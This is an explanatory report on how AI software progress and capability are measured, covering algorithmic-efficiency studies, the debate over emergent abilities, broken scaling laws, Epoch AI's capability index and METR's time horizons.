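Suppose an old and a new recipe do equally well at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but k is 0.15 for the old one and 0.18 for the new one. The new recipe needs 3.2 times less compute to match what the old one achieves with 10²² FLOP, and ten times less to match what the old one achieves with 10²⁵ FLOP. The new recipe is the same in both comparisons, so its advantage grew only because the training runs got larger.

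Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that this has happened on a large scale. They tried to explain a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If a series of inventions produced that gain, measuring the gain from each and multiplying them together should give roughly the same total.

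The first experiments were ablations, which remove one component of a model at a time to measure how much more compute it then needs to perform as well. The changes tested included different activation functions, ways of encoding word order and optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training). Most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, made a small model 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

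Some innovations were hard to test this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures for them from other research. Better datasets might contribute a factor of three, mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each piece of text) a factor of two, and better ways of splitting text into units a factor of about 1.6. Combined with the innovations they tested, these give a total gain of about 76-fold, nearly 300 times smaller than the estimate they were trying to explain.

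They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as modern transformers to reach a fairly easy error threshold, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, because the transformers' error fell faster as compute increased. By contrast, error fell at almost the same rate for a modern transformer and one without several of the improvements made since 2017, so those improvements seem to reduce the compute needed by a similar factor at any scale.

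The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Developers who followed Kaplan scaling, influential advice from 2020, put too much compute into model size. The Chinchilla scaling laws corrected this in 2022 by increasing model size and training text in proportion. The mistake wasted little compute in small runs, but the waste grew with scale.

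When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the training runs of 2023, at about 10²² FLOP, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan scaling | 352 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| Changes that do not depend on scale | 2.6 |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for dividing up factors that multiply. Better data or many small innovations might explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap to the original figure of 22,000.

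The experiments are good evidence that transformers scale better than LSTMs, but the 88% figure is less certain. Epoch AI objected to an earlier version of the study because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The extrapolation therefore covers about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in a slope grow large over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference in slopes by 25%, the two changes still accounted for most of the gains. They also acknowledged that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists efficiency estimates at several scales among the data that researchers still lack.

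If gains do depend on scale, a jump could appear in large training runs without showing up first in small experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports tests in which scale-dependent methods did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A developer may therefore learn how well a method works only by paying for a large run, perhaps years after somebody invented it. A break in the trend in 2024 could therefore come from an earlier discovery.

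The gain also becomes impossible to divide cleanly between software and compute. If a developer goes from the old invented recipe at 10²³ FLOP to the new one at 10²⁵ FLOP, capability rises by 1.1 units. The new recipe is 0.28 units better than the old one at the smaller scale and 0.41 units better at the larger scale, so either figure could be called the contribution of software. The difference of about 0.14 units arises only because the developer changed both the recipe and the scale. A method that holds k at its old value, as Ho and colleagues do, counts all of this difference as software.

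The choice of comparison can make software appear to improve when it hasn't. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who keep using the same mixture-of-experts transformer and only increase its training compute. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. If those developers suddenly increased compute faster, the comparison with LSTMs would make software progress appear to accelerate.

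### Better algorithms or better data?

Better training data counts as software progress under the definition used here, because it raises capability without adding compute. But the methods above can't show whether a jump came from better data or a new algorithm.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12, and better model recipes were equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7.

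Changing data and algorithms together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is well below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate gains of 12 and 3.7, a shortfall similar to the one in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations. It is also much slower than earlier estimates from published models. Patel and Han give several reasons, including the small scale of their runs, the easy benchmarks and the lack of synthetic data (training text written by other AI models). They also note that careful data selection may help small models more than large ones, and that many model improvements were valuable because they made very large training runs possible. Their result is therefore good evidence that data matters, but not that it contributed three times as much as algorithms at the frontier.

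Beren Millidge had argued much the same in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which describes 2022 to 2024 as mostly a period of scaling up models and data. Millidge saw signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more since then, particularly those that made reinforcement learning work for language models. Data had helped there too, because models first had to become good enough to succeed at some tasks and earn rewards to learn from.

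The main estimates now look like this:

| Estimate | What it is based on | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models on many benchmarks | 6-fold |
| MIRI | Later models that match earlier ones | 60-fold (mean), 16-fold (median) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1-fold |
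| Patel and Han | Small training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |

The studies in the first two rows use different models, measures of capability and assumptions, and those differences alone could produce a gap of this size. The two rows therefore don't show that software progress doubled its pace. A comparison of the rate across two periods is only meaningful if the same method is used for both.

The rate of software progress is still uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The estimate with the most weight concerns inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses to produce an answer. Tadepalli found that the rate of software progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself through software alone, more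 than all the other inputs together.

### What imitates a software jump

A jump in software progress appears as a sudden rise in capability at equal compute. Over long periods, the effect of better software is easy to see. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does far better on MMLU than GPT-3, from 2020, although both took about the same training compute. Epoch AI calculates from this comparison that software improved two- to fivefold a year. Detecting a jump requires finding such a difference between models released months apart, and over so short a period, ordinary variation between models strongly affects the comparison.

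In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson measured this variation using 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their regression separates the effects of training compute, release period and developer, leaving a remainder specific to each model. Among the main developers, a model at the 90th percentile of this remainder was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. If the spread is symmetrical, one model in ten is at least 6.4 times as efficient as is typical for its developer and period, which is about the size of the software gain in the worked example above.

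Scores that combine many benchmarks should vary less than this, since a model tuned for one test gains little on the others. Still, comparing just two models can be badly misleading. Ho and colleagues mention that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, in a year. The gap more likely reflects different choices by the two companies.

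An unusually large training run can be mistaken for better software if its compute is underestimated. Developers of the leading models often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have to estimate it. If the true figure is three times the estimate, the model's b will be 0.185 units too high, and its software will seem seven months ahead of the trend. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, estimated training compute rose about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best-scoring models in the first and last periods of their data. On their scale, that increase alone should have raised the score by more than the actual gain, since GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute. They conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This need not conflict with the roughly even split between compute and software in Ho and colleagues' figures, because fivefold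 growth a year would have given at most a 25-fold increase in compute between those two models.

Standard estimates can also miss part of the compute, because most of them capture post-training poorly. Developers publish little about how much compute it takes. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes GPT-5's use of less training compute than GPT-4.5 to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. If a developer moves compute to a stage that outsiders don't count, its software will appear to improve.

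In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from while using 3% of the compute. Counting only the small model's compute gives a gain of more than thirtyfold, but this omits the compute used to train the large model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation also explains most of the apparent gain in inference efficiency.

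Distillation is a bigger problem for measures of catch-up than for measures of the frontier, because a distilled model usually does not surpass its teacher. Ho and colleagues removed known distilled models from their main analysis, and putting them back changed the estimate only from sixfold to fivefold a year. But developers do not always disclose distillation, and the teacher may be a model they have never released. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o3, a frontier model, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

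A better training dataset can raise capability at equal compute as abruptly as a new algorithm can. How general the gain is depends on the data. If a developer collects many problems similar to those in popular benchmarks, scores may rise much more than usefulness does. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers report results with benchmarks on which they do not. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Synthetic data also makes it harder to separate software gains from compute gains, because generating it takes compute that is rarely counted in a model's training total.

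**More inference compute.** A model can often score higher if it writes a longer chain of reasoning or makes several attempts at a problem. F includes only training compute, so the whole improvement goes into b. Some of that improvement may be real software progress, since a model has to learn to use the extra time well, but some of it comes from more computing power used at inference. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no record of how much inference compute each one used. Separating the two parts would require comparing old and new models at equal training compute and equal inference compute, and developers seldom publish enough information for outsiders to do that.

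## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow, or do the scores only make it look so?

The methods for separating software from compute mostly assume that capability rises smoothly with the logarithm of training compute. This seems roughly true of averages over many tasks. On some individual tasks, though, researchers have found that models score no better than chance until they reach a certain scale and then do much better. If abilities really arrive this suddenly, a developer could cause a jump in a benchmark score by training a bigger model with the same methods, and observers could mistake the jump for a breakthrough in software.

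Scaling laws describe a model's loss, which is its prediction error averaged over tokens (words or pieces of words). Loss usually falls smoothly as scale increases, following a power law in which every tenfold increase lowers it by about the same percentage. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured this for Pythia, a family of open language models. The fitted exponent of 0.083 means that a model with ten times as many parameters had about 17% lower loss, although the largest Pythia model did not fit the curve.

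### The claim of emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected cases where scores did not follow this smooth pattern. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply, GPT-3 at 2 × 10²² FLOP and LaMDA at 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP clearly did better.

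Some techniques also helped only in larger models. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer helped with maths problems only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Further training on examples of instructions made models trained with 7 × 10²¹ FLOP or less worse, but improved one trained with 10²³. A similarly titled survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 abilities on Wei's list.

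BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that many researchers contributed, came with a way to measure the pattern, called breakthroughness. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), give the formula, which in words is

breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ √(median squared change between neighbouring model sizes)

The result is positive if the highest-scoring model is larger than the lowest-scoring one, and negative otherwise. Three invented series, each with five model sizes, show how it works.

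| Scores, from the smallest model to the largest | Highest − lowest | Typical change | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2, 40 | 39 | 1 | 39 |
| 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 1.1, 3.0 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |

The measure separates the steady climb in the first row from the leap in the second. But it also gives a high value to the third row, where the largest model gained only two points, because the smaller models' scores were so flat. A high value is a reason to look at a curve more closely, but it is little evidence of how much a model improved.

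### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow, the probability p of getting a token right rises smoothly too. But if a task counts as solved only when L tokens in a row are correct, and errors are independent, the score is about p raised to the power L. The table shows how the score on a ten-step task changes as accuracy on each step rises 15 percentage points at a time.

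| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The first improvement raises the score by about one point and the last by 49. On a test with only 100 questions, the first model would probably get none right and the second one or two, so the early progress would be invisible.

Multiple-choice scores can jump for a different reason. A model gets the point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. If it gives the correct option 30% and a wrong one 32%, it scores nothing, but a shift of two or three percentage points would earn full marks. On a test with many questions, these jumps should mostly average out, unless the correct option becomes the most probable on many questions at around the same scale.

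Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only exactly correct answers, performance on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, performance improved smoothly. Once they had generated enough additional test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

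They found possible emergent abilities under at most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. More than 92% of the cases Wei had labelled by hand used either exact match or the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small transformers got steadily better at recognising handwritten characters as they grew. When the researchers gave credit only if a model classified every character in a short series correctly, the same kind of model appeared to gain the ability suddenly.

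Selection is also a problem. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and ten model families, which gives tens of thousands of curves to search. Some would show a jump by chance, much as a few very large improvements should appear in the records on the 435 benchmarks that Erdil and Sevilla studied.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, and found on six BIG-bench tasks that loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They doubted that this was the full explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer has only one part. The multiple-choice argument partly answers that objection, but their other point still stands, that the improvement in loss did not tell them at what scale the score would rise sharply.

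The experiments are good evidence that the choice of metric can produce a jump, and that it probably did in many published cases. They don't show that the metric causes every jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues said that language models might still have emergent abilities. The team could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, three large models for which researchers had claimed such abilities, because outsiders had no access to them.

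A jump that comes from the metric can still matter in practice, because one wrong digit makes a sum wrong and one bad line can stop a program from running. For someone who needs all ten steps done correctly, a model that succeeds 60% of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 11% of the time, even if accuracy on each step improved gradually.

### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

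In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared scores on 12 tests with each model's loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whether they were small and trained for longer or large and trained for less time.

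On eight tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability the model gives the correct option and the Brier score, and found the same threshold.

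This directly challenges the LaMDA result, because Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to make jumps disappear. Du and colleagues point out that a Brier score can improve when a model has learned nothing about the answers. On a question with four options, a model that gives 70% to a wrong option and 10% to each of the others has a Brier score of 1.32, where lower is better. If it becomes unsure and gives every option 25%, its score falls to 0.75. In their experiment the Brier score improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the best score a model can get without using the question.

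The result is strong evidence against the view that better metrics always remove the threshold. But scores climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2, so the pattern looks more like a change in slope than a jump. The value of 2.2 also applies only to models that are trained on the same text and split it into tokens the same way. Du and colleagues did not try continuous measures on the maths problems.

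Better training methods lower the loss at a given amount of compute, so even a modest improvement in software could carry a model past a loss threshold and start a rapid rise in its score. LLaMA-13B, for instance, did better on MMLU than the much larger GPT-3, with less training compute. Software would cause such a rise, but the size of the rise would be a poor guide to how much the software had improved.

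Researchers usually train one model at each size, so a curve of scores against size may depend partly on chance. A number called the seed determines the random settings each training run starts from and the random order in which it sees its data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones, using 200 seeds for each size. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle longer numbers well and those that had not. On a similar counting task, some seeds produced a sudden jump as models grew, while others produced a nearly straight line.

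Suppose, for example, that a successful training run scores 80 and a failed one scores 0, and that the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises evenly from 8 to 72. But someone who trains only one model at each size might record 0, 0, 80, 80 and 80, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size.

Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they measured the largest loss on any token of an answer, which changes continuously, so exact-match scoring alone did not produce the clusters. The first successful runs did appear abruptly, however, once the models had three layers, or two attention heads (the parts that let a transformer relate one token to another) in each layer. Smaller models seemed unable to learn the skill at all. The minimum size in these experiments was well below the size at which a typical run succeeded.

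Zhao and colleagues tested larger language models without training them from scratch. They took two small Qwen2.5 models, replaced their final layers with random values, and trained them further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, nearly all copies of the smaller model scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the required format. With 10%, some copies still scored close to zero, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. With more than 20%, every copy scored around 25% or higher. Copies of the larger model did so consistently with 10%. Loss on the MMLU questions also formed clusters, while ordinary training loss did not.

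Part of the sudden rise on MMLU may therefore come from models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions rather than suddenly gaining knowledge. This can't explain all of it, because in the study by Du and colleagues, scores rose smoothly on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. The maths problems also had the same threshold as MMLU, even though they weren't multiple choice.

The seed experiments are convincing for small models. We don't know how far they apply to frontier models, because nobody can afford to train hundreds of those. If they do apply, a sudden improvement between two releases could be partly due to good luck in the second training run.

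### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues could explain how abilities appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. It treats what a network learns as many separate skills and facts, called quanta, each of which is either learned or not. In this model, a network learns the most often used quanta first, and making it larger or training it on more data lets it learn less often used ones too.

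The model assumes that how often each quantum is useful for predicting text follows a power law. The probability that the kth quantum on the list is useful is proportional to k^−(α+1), so after a network has learned the first n, the loss it could still remove is proportional to n^−α. If α is 0.4, the hundredth quantum is useful about 630 times less often than the first. Learning it might take a network from failure to success on some narrow task but would hardly change the average loss, so thousands of such steps add up to a smooth curve.

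Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with this structure. It had 500 subtasks, some far more common than others, and in each one a network had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, while the average loss followed a power law. On this account, a task that needs one quantum, or several close together on the list, should show a jump, and a task whose quanta are far apart should improve steadily.

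The evidence from real language models is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. A few tokens showed a single sharp drop, but most improved at several scales. The theory can explain this if most predictions draw on many quanta, but one would also expect steady improvement if there were no quanta. They acknowledged that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be differences between seeds. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a related model in which networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, which would make individual abilities less sudden too.

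### Why breaks in scaling are hard to predict

An ordinary power law has a constant slope on a graph with logarithmic axes, so it can't describe a curve that stays flat and then turns. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, joined several power laws together. With a single break, their formula is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error and x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute, data or the number of parameters. The constant a is the error that would remain at unlimited scale, and b sets the overall level. The slope on logarithmic axes is c₀ before the break and c₀ + c₁ after it. The break is at x = d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. Each further break adds another factor like the last one.

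A break in this formula is always a change in slope. An apparent jump in a score is a steep stretch of the curve, which may flatten again at a second break.

The formula also shows why a sharp break is hard to predict. Suppose c₁ is 5 and f is 0.1, and ignore the constant a. At half the scale of the break, the error is only 0.05% below the old power law, too little to distinguish from noise. At twice the scale of the break, it is 32 times lower than the old power law. A forecaster whose largest model is at half the scale of the break could fit the data equally well with almost any value of c₁, or with no break at all. A gentler break gives more warning. If f were 1, the error would already be 38% below the old power law at a tenth of the scale of the break.

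Caballero and colleagues trained a small transformer on four-digit addition with different numbers of examples, and its performance changed sharply at around 415 examples. Even after averaging over more than 1,000 training runs for each amount of data, they could predict the rest of the curve only if they included results from training sets of at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, they still needed data from about 415 examples, very close to the break. Repeating small experiments more often would therefore not have been enough to predict the rest of the curve.

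The formula works well once some of the data come from beyond a break. It gave the best predictions for larger scales on 69% of the image tasks tested and 75% of the language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the next-best formulas. Predicting results at larger scales is a better test than fitting past data, because a curve with enough breaks can fit almost any smooth series.

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several quantities at once, including model size, training data and the number of inference steps. A break can then depend on a combination of these quantities, so a model trained on more data might reach the break at a smaller size. They report considerably more accurate predictions than earlier formulas gave. But the new formula includes the old one as a special case, so there is no reason to think it can locate a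 sharp break far beyond the data.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces a fixed formula with a predictor that uses more information than compute or loss alone. It still describes reliable prediction of how scores on particular tasks will scale as an open challenge, largely because tasks scale so differently. A more direct approach is to train small models on the task itself. Zhao and colleagues cite 2024 work by Snell and others which found that this can bring out an ability at a smaller scale than usual. This could give developers some warning, but only about abilities they have thought to test for.

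### What a sudden score is evidence of

Graphs of emergent abilities usually have a logarithmic axis for compute, which makes improvements that took a lot of compute look abrupt. Even if a score were exactly proportional to training compute, so that each additional FLOP raised it by the same amount, its curve on such a graph would look nearly flat at first and then rise steeply.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
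|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.05% |
| 10²² | 0.5% |
| 10²³ | 5% |
| 10²⁴ | 50% |

These points form a straight line when compute is plotted on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis they are equally spaced horizontally, even though the last step added ten times as much compute as the step before it, so the curve seems to run along the bottom of the graph and then rise sharply at the end.

A real example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it. A version of Google's PaLM trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP did not do clearly better than chance, but a larger version trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times as much compute, did. On an ordinary axis starting at zero, the gap between the two versions would take up almost nine-tenths of the graph. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for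 frontier language models, an eightfold increase takes about 16 months. An ability that appears suddenly on a graph of scale can therefore emerge fairly slowly over time, unless a developer makes the whole increase in compute in a single release.

The same test shows how easily people can misjudge the role of software. GPT-3's developers suggested that it might have failed because of its architecture or training objective, and proposed a different design. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM succeeded without that redesign. Someone who believed the developers' explanation and saw only PaLM's score would probably have inferred a software breakthrough.

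A sudden rise on one benchmark shows that a model can now do something, in the form tested, that earlier models could not do reliably. On its own, it is weak evidence that underlying progress has sped up, and even weaker evidence that software is the reason. The evidence is stronger if the rise remains when evaluators give partial credit, add more questions and test models of intermediate size. Agreement between a few benchmarks adds less than it seems to, since scores on all four tests in the study by Du and colleagues began to rise at the same loss. A simultaneous rise on many benchmarks that differ in difficulty, subject and scoring would be much harder to explain as an effect of one threshold or one metric.

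## How can scores from different benchmarks be joined into one trend?

Checking whether many benchmarks rose at the same time is harder than it sounds, because each one covers only a limited band of difficulty, so equal gains in ability produce unequal gains in score. A simple formula describes this:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises with capability, and the S-shaped function σ keeps the score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The table shows how the score changes with equal steps in capability on a benchmark with α = 5 and D = 2.

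| Rise in C | Score before | Score after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.7% | 7.6% | 7 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 7.6% | 50% | 42 |
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 50% | 92.4% | 42 |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | 92.4% | 99.3% | 7 |

If each step took a year, a forecaster who watched only this benchmark would see progress speed up sixfold and later slow down sixfold, even though capability rose by half a unit every year.

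### Fitting models and benchmarks together

Ho and colleagues estimated software progress using capability scores, which they calculated by applying this formula to many benchmarks at once. The method is similar to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. It works because some models have scores on more than one benchmark.

Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new model only on a hard one, and both scored 50%. A third model was tested on both, and scored 92% on the easy one and 8% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 5, the third model's capability is half a unit above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and half a unit below that of the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore one unit harder, so the new model is one unit more capable than the old one, even though the two were never tested on the same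 benchmark.

In practice the slopes are unknown too. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The fit used no release dates or compute figures, so it didn't force capability to rise steadily over time.

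The scores alone don't determine the scale's unit or its zero point. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, it is meaningless to call a model that scores 143 "10% more capable" than one that scores 130.

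Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer way of fitting the index, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. It also illustrates why slopes matter. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty on the index, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 145 to 150 on the index should gain about 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI, so the same improvement looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI.

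Before fitting scores, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero and corrects for known errors in the questions, according to its *Included benchmarks*. In the first version of the maths benchmark FrontierMath, such errors affected 43% of the questions in the easier tiers. Epoch AI also takes each model's best score across settings such as thinking effort. The index can therefore rise because a model uses more inference compute, and that rise can be mistaken for a jump in software progress.

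The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is hard to estimate because most models still score near zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates it. Epoch AI also refits everything when new results arrive, so an old model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

A single number also leaves out differences in what models are good at, which appear in the residuals, the gaps between a model's real scores and those predicted from its capability. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software repair benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks involving images.

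For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average, so one number captures most of what these tests measure. But the unexplained variation matters when only one or two models set the frontier. If the leading model is especially strong at coding and Epoch AI adds several coding benchmarks, the frontier may rise without any general improvement.

### Timing the tasks on people

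METR's time horizon uses nearly the same formula, but METR measures difficulty directly, by timing people. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score most of them. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no usable time, someone with relevant expertise estimates one. Each AI model then tries every task several times, and METR fits the curve

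chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm of h serves as the capability term and the logarithm of t as the difficulty term. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should succeed 80% of the time on half-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, the 80% horizon is only seven and a half minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability.

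METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

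Horizons at higher reliability are much harder to measure. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had been timed on people. On the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. For the same models, the new tasks shortened the doubling time of the trend since 2023 by about a fifth. METR suspects that the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

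Estimates of very long horizons are unreliable because fitting the curve requires tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model succeeds half the time. No task in the January suite takes more than 30 hours, and the strongest models could already do most of the long ones. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

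Because there are so few long tasks, results on short tasks also affect the estimate. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it now had more successes. The original failures had made the fitted curve slope more gently, and a gentler curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to about seven hours.

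The human times are also noisy. METR found that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates made without timing fall within a factor of four. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

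If every human time is too long by the same factor, the whole trend line moves up on a logarithmic axis but keeps the same slope, so the error doesn't interfere with finding a break. An error that grows with task length is more serious. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, which could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this had happened.

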